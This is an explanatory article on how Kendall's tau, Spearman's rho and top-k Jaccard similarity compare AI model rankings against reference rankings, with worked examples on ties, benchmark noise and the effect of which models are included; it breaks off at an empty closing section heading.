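# Comparing model rankings with Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and top-k Jaccard similarity

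## Estimated rankings, reference rankings and what it means for them to match

Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and top-k Jaccard similarity measure how closely two rankings of the same items agree. Charles Spearman published his coefficient in 1904 and Maurice Kendall published his in 1938, and both are standard tools in statistics. Researchers who evaluate AI models use all three measures to check whether they can trust an inexpensive way of ranking models, such as a short test, an automatic grader or a translated exam. They compare the ranking it produces with one from a fuller or better evaluation.

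### How a model ranking arises

Most model rankings start from a benchmark, which is a set of test items, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. The evaluator runs every model on the items and sorts the models by average score. Sorting produces an order whether or not the models really differ. Suppose one model answers 71 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 69. They may well get the same result on 80 of the questions, with only the first model correct on 11 of the other 20 and only the second correct on 9. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 82% of the time, so a two-question lead is very weak evidence that the first model is better.

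Near-ties like this can fill most of a leaderboard. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from the coding site LeetCode, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. After allowing for the limited number of problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard at the 95% level, including both pairs in the top three. A language model's output is partly random, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. The scores also depended on which problems were used, since a different set of 99 would have suited some models better and others worse. Repeated runs average out only the randomness in the answers. Here they could narrow a model's confidence interval by 23% at most, because models usually passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Reducing the rest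 of the error requires more problems.

Some positions in a ranking can also be more certain than others. *TraceDance* (2026), which describes a system for building benchmarks from records of AI agents at work, reports pass rates for nine models on 107 benchmarks. It resampled the benchmarks with replacement 5,000 times and recomputed the ranking each time. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples. The next four models, with pass rates from 27.2% to 29.3%, traded places 2 to 5 among themselves, and the last four traded places 6 to 9.

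With enough data, the opposite problem arises because even tiny differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where mid-ranked models differed significantly although their accuracies were almost the same. They suggest that evaluators set a margin, for example two percentage points, and treat models whose accuracies differ by less than that as equivalent.

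### The true ranking and its substitutes

The *true ranking* is the order that error-free measurement of the quality of interest would give. In the notation of Neuhof and Benjamini, each model j has a true score μ_j, and its true rank is one more than the number of models with a higher true score:

r_j = 1 + #{k ≠ j : μ_k > μ_j}

An evaluator sees only an average over a limited number of items, which differs from μ_j by an unknown amount. The same problem arises in any ranking based on samples. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, work through it for countries in the PISA school tests, where we can observe the scores of the pupils who sat the test but not how well each country educates its children.

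Which ranking counts as true depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, wrote guidance on this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. An evaluator can estimate benchmark accuracy closely by running the benchmark many times. Estimating generalized accuracy requires treating the questions as a sample, which makes the uncertainty larger. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

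The choice of population affected how clearly models could be ranked on MMLU. Neuhof and Benjamini had results for 15 models, with 100 wordings of the prompt and 100 questions from each subject. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, they could tell the models apart clearly. But when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a larger population of subjects, the possible ranks overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth from the top. The average scores were identical in both analyses, which differed only in the population the ranking was meant to describe.

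Even a perfectly measured average depends on the mix of data behind it. *The Post-GCN Decade Revisited* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about leaderboards for models that learn from networks of linked data, such as citations between papers. In an invented example, model P scores 80 on one kind of data and 60 on another, while model Q scores 65 and 70. With equal weights, P leads by 70 to 67.5. If the second kind makes up three quarters of the benchmark, Q leads by 68.75 to 65, although the individual scores are unchanged. So P and Q have no true overall ranking until someone fixes the weights.

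Researchers usually can't determine the true ranking, so they use an observed one, the *reference ranking*, in its place. Papers often call it the ground truth, the gold standard or the oracle, which can make it sound more certain than it is. The *estimated ranking* comes from the cheaper or newer evaluation that the researchers want to check.

Every agreement figure in such a study measures how closely the estimated ranking matches the reference ranking. The estimate's agreement with the true ranking may be higher or lower. Even a perfect estimate will not fully match a reference that contains errors, and any errors the two rankings share will inflate their agreement.

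### Three questions about a match

Evaluators who ask whether two rankings match may mean one of three things. Someone who publishes a leaderboard wants to know whether the whole order is right. A company that can afford careful trials of three models wants to know whether the top three are the right ones, and cares little about their order. A developer who will deploy one model wants to know whether the top-ranked model is actually the best.

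Statisticians have long treated these questions separately. The 1977 textbook on selecting and ordering populations by Gibbons, Olkin and Sobel has separate chapters on choosing the best population, choosing the t best out of k, and ordering all k, according to the contents listed by the bookseller Woodslane. Chetverikov and colleagues likewise provide one procedure for the rank of a single country, another for all ranks at once, and a third for the set of countries that could be among the best few.

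The answers can differ on the same data. In *TraceDance*, Claude Opus 4.8 is clearly the best model and the set of the best five is also clear, but the set of the best three is not, because any of several models could come second or third. The full order is even less certain.

The three measures fit these questions unevenly:

- Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models and reflects how often the two rankings put the pair in the same order.
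- Spearman's rho compares each model's position in one ranking with its position in the other, and reacts strongly when a model lands far from its place.
- Jaccard similarity of the top k looks only at the first k places and shows how far the two rankings put the same models there, in whatever order.

Tau and rho compare the whole order, while Jaccard similarity compares only the top k models. An evaluator who cares only about the best model can set k to 1, but the result then shows only whether the two rankings agree on that model. It is often more useful to measure how well the chosen model performs, since choosing one that is nearly as good as the best does little harm. In *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict failures in data centres. They used Kendall's tau for the whole order and Jaccard similarity for the top three, and then measured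 how well the top-ranked model predicted failures.

### Four example rankings

Ten imaginary models, ranked from A (best) to J (worst), illustrate the differences. Four evaluations, W, X, Y and Z, each get the order wrong in a different way.

| Ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| W | C | B | A | F | E | D | G | H | I | J |
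| X | D | E | A | B | C | F | G | H | I | J |
| Y | A | B | C | D | E | I | J | F | G | H |
| Z | B | C | D | E | F | G | A | H | I | J |

In W, A and C have changed places, and so have D and F. The top three places still hold the right three models, so a company making a shortlist of three would be unaffected. But a developer who took only the top model would get C, the third best.

The only error in X is that it ranks models D and E ahead of A, B and C. A, B and C are still in order among themselves, and every model from F down is in its correct place. A shortlist of three would contain D, E and A and miss B and C, while a shortlist of five would contain exactly the right models. How good X looks therefore depends on how many places the evaluator considers.

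Y contains the same kind of error as X, five places further down. It ranks I and J ahead of F, G and H, but the first five places are correct. Anyone choosing a single model or a shortlist of up to five would do as well with Y as with the true ranking. Y is less useful for deciding which weak models to retire, because it puts the two worst models in sixth and seventh place.

Z misplaces only one model. It ranks A, the best of the ten, seventh, which moves B to G up one place each. The other nine are in the correct order relative to one another. A developer who chose the top-ranked model would get B, the second best, which may be almost as good as A or far worse. The ranks don't show which, because they don't include the size of the differences between scores.

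### What can stand in for the truth

**Simulated scores** are the only stand-in for which the true ranking is known exactly, because the researcher sets it. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, started with the scores of search systems in three existing test collections and treated each system's average score in a collection as its true score. They then simulated 30,000 new collections, each with 10 to 100 search topics, and compared the ranking from each with the true ranking. The simulated scores were realistic in that they kept the distributions and correlations of the real ones. This method can show how well a limited sample recovers a known order under conditions like those simulated, but not whether the search topics represent what users want.

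The usual reference for a shorter test is the full benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses full-benchmark scores as the ground truth for its predictions. A good match means that the short test can replace the long one, but not that the long one ranks models correctly. If the short test reuses questions from the long one, a lucky answer counts in both and raises the agreement.

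The full evaluation may also be unable to separate some models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a score called Bayes@80 as its gold standard on four sets of competition mathematics problems. When models with overlapping intervals share a rank, there are at most 11 distinct ranks on AIME'25, compared with as many as 14 on two of the other sets. If an estimated ranking reverses two tied models, a comparison with the strict order counts this as an error, even though the full evaluation doesn't show which model is better.

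Researchers can use **labelled data**, which includes the correct answers, to test methods that rank models without using those answers. Lyu and colleagues had several methods rank old failure-prediction models for a coming period, then used the true outcomes from that period to build what they call a hypothetical oracle. This reference is strong for the period and performance measure they chose, but applies less safely to later periods, because the data in such systems drift and the best model may change from one month to the next.

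**Human judgments** serve as the reference when researchers want to replace human graders with a language model. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) compares a leaderboard of search systems based on manual relevance judgments with leaderboards based on UMBRELA, an automatic judge, run with different language models. It also measures how often the judge and the humans give the same passage the same grade. The leaderboards can match even when many grades differ, because errors on single passages may cancel out in a system's average.

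Errors may also fail to cancel out for one particular system. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports a system that scored 0.81 under the automatic judge and 0.63 under human assessors. When human judgments are the reference, that gap is counted as the automatic judge's error. But people also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so a close match only supports the claim that the judge could replace these assessors for ranking these systems.

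**Another benchmark** is the weakest stand-in, because the two tests may measure different abilities. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on 14 datasets and found that rankings were stable among datasets with a similar geometric structure but changed considerably between structures. Low agreement between two benchmarks may therefore mean that one of them is noisy, or that both are accurate and the models have different strengths. High agreement can also be misleading, because if questions from both benchmarks have leaked into a model's training data, both will rank that model too high.

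## Kendall's tau: counting pairs in the right order

Kendall's tau compares a reference ranking with the estimated ranking one pair of models at a time. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, recommended the coefficient as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. He also derived its distribution over all possible orderings, which is the basis of the usual significance test.

A pair of models is *concordant* if the two rankings place them in the same order, and *discordant* if the orders are opposite. Let C be the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant pairs (these are counts and have nothing to do with models C and D in the example rankings). A list of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. When no two models share a place,

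τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for two identical rankings and −1 for a ranking and its reverse. A random order gets about half the pairs right, so its τ is 0 on average.

### Counting the pairs

Ranking X from the four examples has the order D, E, A, B, C, F, G, H, I, J, while the true order is alphabetical. Ten models make 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. To find the discordant ones, go down ranking X and count, for each model, how many models below it belong above it:

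- Model D has A, B and C below it, which makes 3 discordant pairs.
- Model E also has A, B and C below it, which makes 3 more.
- None of the other eight models has a better model below it.

That gives 6 discordant pairs and 39 concordant ones, so τ = (39 − 6)/45 = 0.733. Counting the same way for the other three rankings gives the same total.

| Ranking | Discordant pairs | Number | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
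| W | A–B, A–C, B–C, D–E, D–F, E–F | 6 | 0.733 |
| X | A–D, B–D, C–D, A–E, B–E, C–E | 6 | 0.733 |
| Y | F–I, G–I, H–I, F–J, G–J, H–J | 6 | 0.733 |
| Z | A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, A–F, A–G | 6 | 0.733 |

The number of discordant pairs is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that would turn one ranking into the other. Correcting Z takes six swaps to move A back to the top, and correcting W takes three swaps in each of its two scrambled groups. Every swap counts equally wherever it happens in the ranking, so Y, whose first five places are correct, scores no better than X, which has the fourth-best model in first place.

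With ten models, each extra discordant pair lowers τ by 2/45, or about 0.04. With five models there are only ten pairs and each extra discordant one lowers τ by 0.2, so a single pair separates τ = 0.8 from τ = 0.6.

### What a value of τ means

Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so C equals the number of all pairs minus D. Putting that into the definition gives

τ = 1 − 2D / (n(n − 1)/2)

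and rearranging gives the share of pairs that the estimated ranking reverses:

share of reversed pairs = (1 − τ)/2

A pair drawn at random from the list has a (1 − τ)/2 chance of being in the wrong order, and *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* interprets τ this way. The share of pairs in the right order, (1 + τ)/2, is the *pairwise accuracy*, which *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) calls decision accuracy.

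| τ | Reversed pairs | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A τ of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs are in the right order, but readers can easily mistake it for half. Pairwise accuracy has the opposite problem, because 60% can sound like a good result even though coin tosses would get 50%.

*RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models predict the results of changes in a company, compares two rankings with a reference ranking of 12 models by how well they predicted real changes. Ranking the models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, which corresponds to a τ of about a third. LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by its users' preferences, lists 11 of the models. It put 60% of their 55 pairs in the right order, which corresponds to a τ of 0.20.

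### Ties

The definition above assumes no ties, but models often tie on small tests. A test of m questions, each attempted once and marked right or wrong, has only m + 1 possible scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and four of those have between 33 and 50 tasks. One of these four, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks and results for 56 combinations of a model with a scaffold, the software through which the model uses tools. If every combination attempts every task once, there are only 46 possible scores, so at least ten combinations must repeat a score that another already has.

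Ties are common even with fewer competitors. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other, they get the same total about 10% of the time on a 30-question test and about 2% of the time on a 1,000-question test. Real models tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes ties even more likely.

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and statisticians have dealt with it in several ways. Write P for the number of all pairs, T₁ for the number of pairs that tie in the reference ranking and T₂ for the number that tie in the estimated ranking. The three standard coefficients are then:

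- **Tau-a** = (C − D)/P. This is the 1938 formula unchanged. Tied pairs add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so τ cannot reach 1 if there are any ties, even when the two rankings are identical.
- **Tau-b** = (C − D)/√((P − T₁)(P − T₂)). Kendall added this correction in 1945. Two identical rankings with ties now have a coefficient of 1.
- **Gamma** = (C − D)/(C + D). Leo Goodman and William Kruskal proposed it in 1954. It leaves out every pair that ties in either ranking.

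All three coincide when there are no ties. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give a small example in which they differ. Six items have reference scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer, M1, gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the top two items. A second scorer, M2, gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which orders every untied pair correctly but also ranks the four tied items.

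| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant pairs | 8 | 9 |
| Discordant pairs | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs tied in both | 6 | 0 |
| Pairs tied in the reference only | 0 | 6 |
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with credit for correct ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

For M2, tau-b is 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.77, because 9 of the 15 pairs are untied in the reference and all 15 are untied in M2's scores. Gamma is a perfect 9/9. The last row shows the measure that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag prefer, in which a scorer gets credit for every pair it orders correctly and every tie it predicts correctly. M1 is far better by this measure.

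Whether M1 should win depends on what the ties mean. In the translation data that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag studied, expert translators had often found no errors in either of two translations, so a tie was good evidence of equal quality. But two models that both answer 21 of 30 questions correctly may be quite different, with the test too short to tell them apart, so it makes little sense to penalise an estimated ranking for separating them. Tau-b is therefore the more sensible default for comparing model rankings on small tests.

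Gamma can be high even when an evaluation hardly distinguishes between models. Suppose a test gives the best of ten models the highest score and the other nine the same lower score. If the reference has no ties, 9 pairs are concordant, none is discordant and 36 are tied. Gamma is 1, tau-b is 0.45 and tau-a is 0.20. With ties, (1 + tau-a)/2 is the share of concordant pairs plus half the share of tied pairs, so it no longer equals pairwise accuracy.

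Papers do not always make clear which coefficient they used. *Don't Pass@k* specifies tau-b, the default in the Python library SciPy. But the organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation conference with a competition for automatic metrics, used four different formulas between 2010 and 2022 and called them all Kendall's tau. The 2013 version was identical to gamma.

If one of the rankings gives every model the same score, tau-b and gamma are both 0/0, which is undefined. When researchers average a coefficient over many small groups, software usually drops the undefined groups. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag showed that a scorer could exploit this. They rounded the scores of a translation metric called Metric-X into a few broad bands. For many source sentences, all the translations then fell into one band, so those sentences dropped out of the average, and the average tau-b of the rest rose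 by a large margin. An evaluator who averages τ over the categories of a benchmark should therefore report how many categories were undefined.

### When chance differences count as order

Exact ties are at least visible. A narrow lead may be pure luck, yet all three coefficients count it as a full win.

Suppose that six of ten models are equally good and the other four clearly differ from them and from one another. The six equal models form 15 pairs. Each evaluation will order these pairs by luck, and if the luck is independent between evaluations, about half of the 15 will be discordant. An estimated ranking that gets all 30 real differences right will then have an expected τ of only 30/45, or 0.67. A reader would conclude from this figure that a sixth of the pairs are in the wrong order, but the discordant pairs are all between equally good models, which have no right order.

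The real-change ranking in *RehearsalBench* has a cluster of this kind. The models in fourth to eighth place score between −1.18 and −0.98, close enough for small differences to reorder them. These five models form 10 of the 66 pairs among the 12 models. If all ten pairs landed in the right order by chance, τ would be 20/66, or 0.30, higher than if all ten landed in the wrong order.

One remedy is to treat uncertain pairs as ties. *Don't Pass@k* recommends that evaluators declare no winner when the two models' intervals overlap. The rule is cautious, since two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is significant. It also doesn't always produce a ranking, because model A's interval may overlap B's and B's may overlap C's while A is clearly ahead of C. An evaluator can still count pairs then, but can't assign each model a rank.

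In a simulation, the study also gave two of 11 models the same true chance of success, 0.3642. An estimated ranking that separates these two but gets the other 54 pairs right has a tau-b of √(54/55), or 0.991, so a single tie lowers tau-b very little.

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replace the yes-or-no count with partial credit. Their field is machine translation, where the reference is a ranking of translation systems by human judges and the estimated ranking comes from an automatic metric. For each pair of systems they calculate a p-value for the claim that the first is better. They do this by swapping the two systems' scores at random, sentence by sentence, 1,000 times, and noting how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system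 is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means that there is no evidence either way. Their measure, *soft pairwise accuracy*, is the average over all pairs of

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Suppose the human judges slightly favour the first system (p = 0.45) and the metric slightly favours the second (p = 0.55). Pairwise accuracy scores this pair 0, but soft pairwise accuracy scores it 0.90 because the judges and the metric both rate the systems as nearly equal. Now suppose the metric strongly favours the first system (p = 0.01) while the judges' preference stays at p = 0.45. Pairwise accuracy scores the pair 1, and soft pairwise accuracy scores it 0.56.

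In the 2022 WMT data for English to German, which had 14 translation systems and 21 metrics, pairwise accuracy took only 11 distinct values, and five metrics shared one of them. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric its own value and separated 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics at the 5% level, compared with 108 for pairwise accuracy. It also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the translation systems. These results don't prove that the new order of the metrics is more correct, because nobody knows the true order. But a measure that gives less weight to differences that could be due to chance would be expected to give steadier results, and WMT adopted it in 2024. On a test large enough to make every difference significant, the two measures give almost the same values.

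### How the choice of models moves τ

A τ value describes two rankings of a particular set of models, and it can change a great deal when the set changes. Suppose an evaluator compares ten models of similar quality and finds 18 discordant pairs out of 45. Then τ = (27 − 18)/45 = 0.20, which is poor. The evaluator now adds ten clearly weaker models, which both rankings place below the first ten and in the same order. The list has grown to 190 pairs: the original 45, another 45 among the new models, and 100 that match an old model with a new one. All 145 additional pairs are concordant, so

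τ = 1 − 36/190 = 0.81

The coefficient has risen from poor to good, but we have learned nothing new about the first ten models. The relevant figure for choosing among them is still 0.20.

Adding models can also lower τ. If two rankings place ten models in the same order, τ = 1. If ten near-identical versions of one weaker model are then added, the two rankings will order those versions by chance, so about 22 of their 45 pairs will be discordant and τ will fall to roughly 0.76.

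Rankings with the same τ over a full list of models can have different values over a subset. Rankings W, X, Y and Z all have τ = 0.733 over ten models, but over the five best models, A to E, τ is 1 for Y, 0.2 for W and Z, and −0.2 for X. Ranking X reverses 6 of the 10 pairs among these five, whereas a random order would reverse 5 on average.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* shows the same effect in real data from 75 search systems. The leaderboards from the automatic judge UMBRELA and from human assessors had a τ of 0.89. Without the bottom 15 systems, some of which any evaluation would have identified as weak, τ was about 0.84. Among the 20 systems that the human assessors rated highest, it was 0.51. Roughly 150 of the 2,775 pairs in the full list were discordant, and about 47 of these were among the 190 pairs in the top 20, so 7% of the pairs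 contained about 30% of the disagreements. The system that UMBRELA put first was fifth according to the humans, and the system that the humans put first was sixth under UMBRELA.

The best systems have closer scores, so errors of the same size reverse more pairs among them. The fall from 0.89 to 0.51 therefore does not show that UMBRELA judges good systems less accurately than bad ones. Some of the errors may also come from the human judgments, which covered only 27 queries. But anyone checking whether a new system beats the best existing ones needs the right order at the top, where the two leaderboards disagreed on nearly one pair in four.

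Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, compared automatic metrics for summaries with human judgments. They calculated tau-b only for pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by less than a set amount, instead of cutting the list at a rank. On a dataset with 16 systems, the metric BERTScore had a tau-b of 0.77 over all pairs but 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest automatic scores.

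ROUGE, the most popular metric in that field, did worse. Almost all of its apparent agreement with people came from pairs of systems that were easy to tell apart. Over all pairs, tau-b was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another, but it fell to 0.08 and 0.0 for pairs within about half a ROUGE point of each other, which is how much new summarisation systems typically improved on earlier ones.

These figures are rough, because the closest fifth of the pairs among 16 systems is only 24 pairs, and the human rankings changed with the documents judged. Two human rankings based on different random draws of the judged documents agreed with a τ of at most 0.85. Deutsch, Dror and Roth therefore recommend collecting more human judgments for systems that are close in quality, and reporting τ for several sizes of score difference alongside the overall τ.

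## Spearman's rho: correlating the ranks

Kendall's tau depends only on how many pairs of models the two rankings order differently. Spearman's rho also depends on how far the models move between the rankings, so it can differ even when tau is the same.

### Calculating ρ

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated on ranks instead of scores. For two lists of numbers x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the Pearson correlation is

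r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between x, each model's rank in the reference ranking, and y, its rank in the estimated ranking. It is 1 when the points (x, y) lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one.

There is a shortcut when no models are tied. Both lists then contain the numbers 1 to n, so they have the same average, and Σ(x − x̄)² and Σ(y − ȳ)² both equal n(n² − 1)/12. Let d = x − y be the number of places a model has moved. Expanding the square gives

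Σd² = 2 × n(n² − 1)/12 − 2Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)

Solving this for the last sum and putting the result into the Pearson formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With ten models, n(n² − 1) is 990. In ranking Z, model A has moved six places and models B to G have moved one place each, so Σd² = 36 + 6 = 42 and ρ = 1 − 252/990 = 0.745.

| Ranking | Places moved | Σd² | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | A, C, D and F by 2 | 16 | 0.903 | 0.733 |
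| X | A, B and C by 2; D and E by 3 | 30 | 0.818 | 0.733 |
| Y | F, G and H by 2; I and J by 3 | 30 | 0.818 | 0.733 |
| Z | A by 6; B to G by 1 | 42 | 0.745 | 0.733 |

Tied models each get the average of the places they occupy. If two models share second and third place, both have rank 2.5. The shortcut formula no longer works with ties, because the ranks are less spread out than the numbers 1 to n, so the evaluator has to use the full Pearson formula.

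The difference can be large. In the earlier example of a test that separates only the best of ten models from the rest, the other nine share places 2 to 10, so each has rank 6. The Pearson formula gives ρ = 0.52, but the shortcut gives 0.64. Breaking the ties by the order of the rows in a file is even worse, because ρ is 1 if the file lists the models in the reference order.

### How ρ weights the reversed pairs

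Like τ, ρ can be worked out from the reversed pairs, but each pair counts in proportion to the distance between the two models. Sack and Úlfarsson (2011), in *Refined inversion statistics on permutations*, proved an identity which implies that, without ties,

Σd² = 2 × (sum of distances over the reversed pairs)

The distance is how many places apart the two models are in the reference ranking. In X, the reversed pairs A–D, B–D and C–D have distances of 3, 2 and 1, and A–E, B–E and C–E have distances of 4, 3 and 2. These add up to 15, and Σd² is twice that, 30. In Z, model A is reversed with each of the six models directly below it, so the distances add up to 21 and Σd² is 42. Measuring the distances in the estimated ranking would change the individual distances but not their total.

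Sack and Úlfarsson also give the total distance over all pairs, which is n(n² − 1)/6, or 165 for ten models. The two coefficients can then be written in the same form:

τ = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs / all pairs)

ρ = 1 − 2 × (distance in reversed pairs / distance in all pairs)

So (1 + ρ)/2 is a pairwise accuracy in which a pair ten places apart counts ten times as much as a pair of neighbours. For X it is 150/165, or 91%, whereas the ordinary pairwise accuracy is 87%.

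Because of this weighting, one long move lowers ρ more than several short ones that reverse the same number of pairs. Suppose an evaluation of ten models swaps A with B, C with D, and so on down the list. It reverses five pairs of neighbours, so τ is 0.78 and ρ is 0.94. Another evaluation moves A down five places and leaves the other models in order. It also reverses five pairs, so τ is the same, but ρ is 0.82.

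### Why ρ is usually larger than τ

From the two formulas, ρ is larger than τ exactly when the reversed pairs are closer together on average than all pairs are, because they then hold a smaller share of the total distance than of the pairs. The average distance over all pairs is (n + 1)/3, or 3.67 for ten models. The reversed pairs in X are 2.5 places apart on average. In Z they are 3.5 places apart, just under 3.67, so its ρ of 0.745 is barely above its τ of 0.733. If A fell from first to tenth, the reversed pairs would be 5 places apart on average, and ρ would be 0.45 while τ was 0.60.

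In most evaluations, similar models swap places more often than very different ones, so ρ is usually larger than τ. In the underlying population, ρ is at least as large as τ if, for every k, a model's chance of landing in the top k of the estimated ranking falls as its true position gets worse. Rockel (2026), in *Kendall and Spearman bounds for Chatterjee's rank correlation under positive dependence*, credits this classical result to Capéraà and Genest. In a particular sample of models, ρ can still be smaller than τ.

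The size of the gap depends on how the scores are distributed. If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, the expected values for a long list of models are

τ = (2/π) arcsin(r) and ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

according to formulas that Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) collect in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*.

| Pearson r | Expected τ | Expected ρ |
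|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A threshold for one coefficient therefore can't be used for the other. Under this model, an evaluator who requires ρ to be at least 0.8 will accept rankings with a τ of about 0.6, in which a fifth of the pairs are reversed. Requiring τ to be at least 0.8 allows at most a tenth of the pairs to be reversed. The expected ρ also depends on the length of the list. At r = 0.9 it is 0.84 for ten models instead of 0.89, whereas the expected τ is 0.71 for any number of models.

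Nor can the table be used to convert a published τ into a ρ, since real scores need not be normal. For long lists, Daniels proved in 1950 that the two coefficients always satisfy

−1 ≤ 3τ − 2ρ ≤ 1

At τ = 0.8, this makes ρ at least 0.70. Durbin and Stuart (1951) also published an upper bound of 1 − (1 − τ)²/2, which is 0.98 here. *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig, 2015) gives the exact limits for every τ. It shows that the 1951 bound is slightly too loose at most values of τ but exact at 0.8, so ρ can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.98.

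Two evaluations of 100 models come close to these extremes:

- The first evaluation sorts the models correctly into ten groups of ten but reverses the order within every group. No model moves more than nine places. Here τ is 0.82 and ρ is 0.98.
- The second moves the five best models to the bottom and leaves the other 95 in order. Here τ is 0.81 and ρ is 0.71.

On τ alone these evaluations look equally good, although the second one is useless for finding the best models.

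### Ranks and raw scores

An evaluator who has the scores could also calculate their Pearson correlation directly. Ranks discard the size of the gaps between models, which can hurt or help the comparison. Suppose five models score 71, 70, 69, 68 and 10 on a full benchmark, and 68, 69, 70, 71 and 10 on a short one. The short benchmark reverses the order of the first four models.

| | Pearson r | ρ | τ |
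|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 0.996 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Without the weakest model | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The Pearson correlation is almost perfect because one very weak model is far from the rest in both lists. That model also raises ρ and τ, but only because it ranks last in both. Its score could be 60 instead of 10 without changing either coefficient.

If the one-point gaps are due to chance, 0.996 is a better description than 0, because the short benchmark has found the only real difference and the rank coefficients understate the agreement. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) raises this objection about text-generation systems, many of which have nearly equal scores. But if the gaps are real and someone has to choose among the top four, the Pearson correlation is badly misleading.

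Xu and colleagues studied mathematically how outliers affect correlation coefficients, using normal data mixed with a small share of far more widely spread points. As the spread of these points grows, the expected Pearson correlation approaches the correlation among the outliers alone, however few there are. For example, if the main data have a correlation of 0.9 and 1% of the points are extreme, uncorrelated outliers, the expected Pearson correlation falls towards 0, but ρ falls only from 0.89 to about 0.86 and τ from 0.71 to 0.70.

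Ranks also remove differences of scale. If five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on an easy test and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a hard one, both tests put the models in the same order, so ρ is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.93, because the points lie on a curve. Ranks can also be used without numerical scores. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) defines Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ to cover ordered categories too, such as grades from "poor" to "excellent".

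Converting scores to ranks can discard useful information. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared Pearson, Spearman and Kendall on 30 sets of human ratings of generated text. They used each coefficient to measure how well 32 automatic metrics agreed with the human ratings. To test stability, they split the texts in half at random 1,000 times and checked whether both halves put the metrics in the same order. Pearson gave the most stable orders, followed by Spearman and then Kendall. Pearson was also the best at telling two metrics apart in significance tests.

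This is a good reason to look at the raw scores, but it doesn't prove that Pearson ranked the metrics correctly, since an outlier present in both halves would also produce a stable result. Kendall's tau-b changed less than the other two coefficients when the scores were rounded to fewer levels, which matters when language models grade answers from 1 to 5.

### When to use τ and when to use ρ

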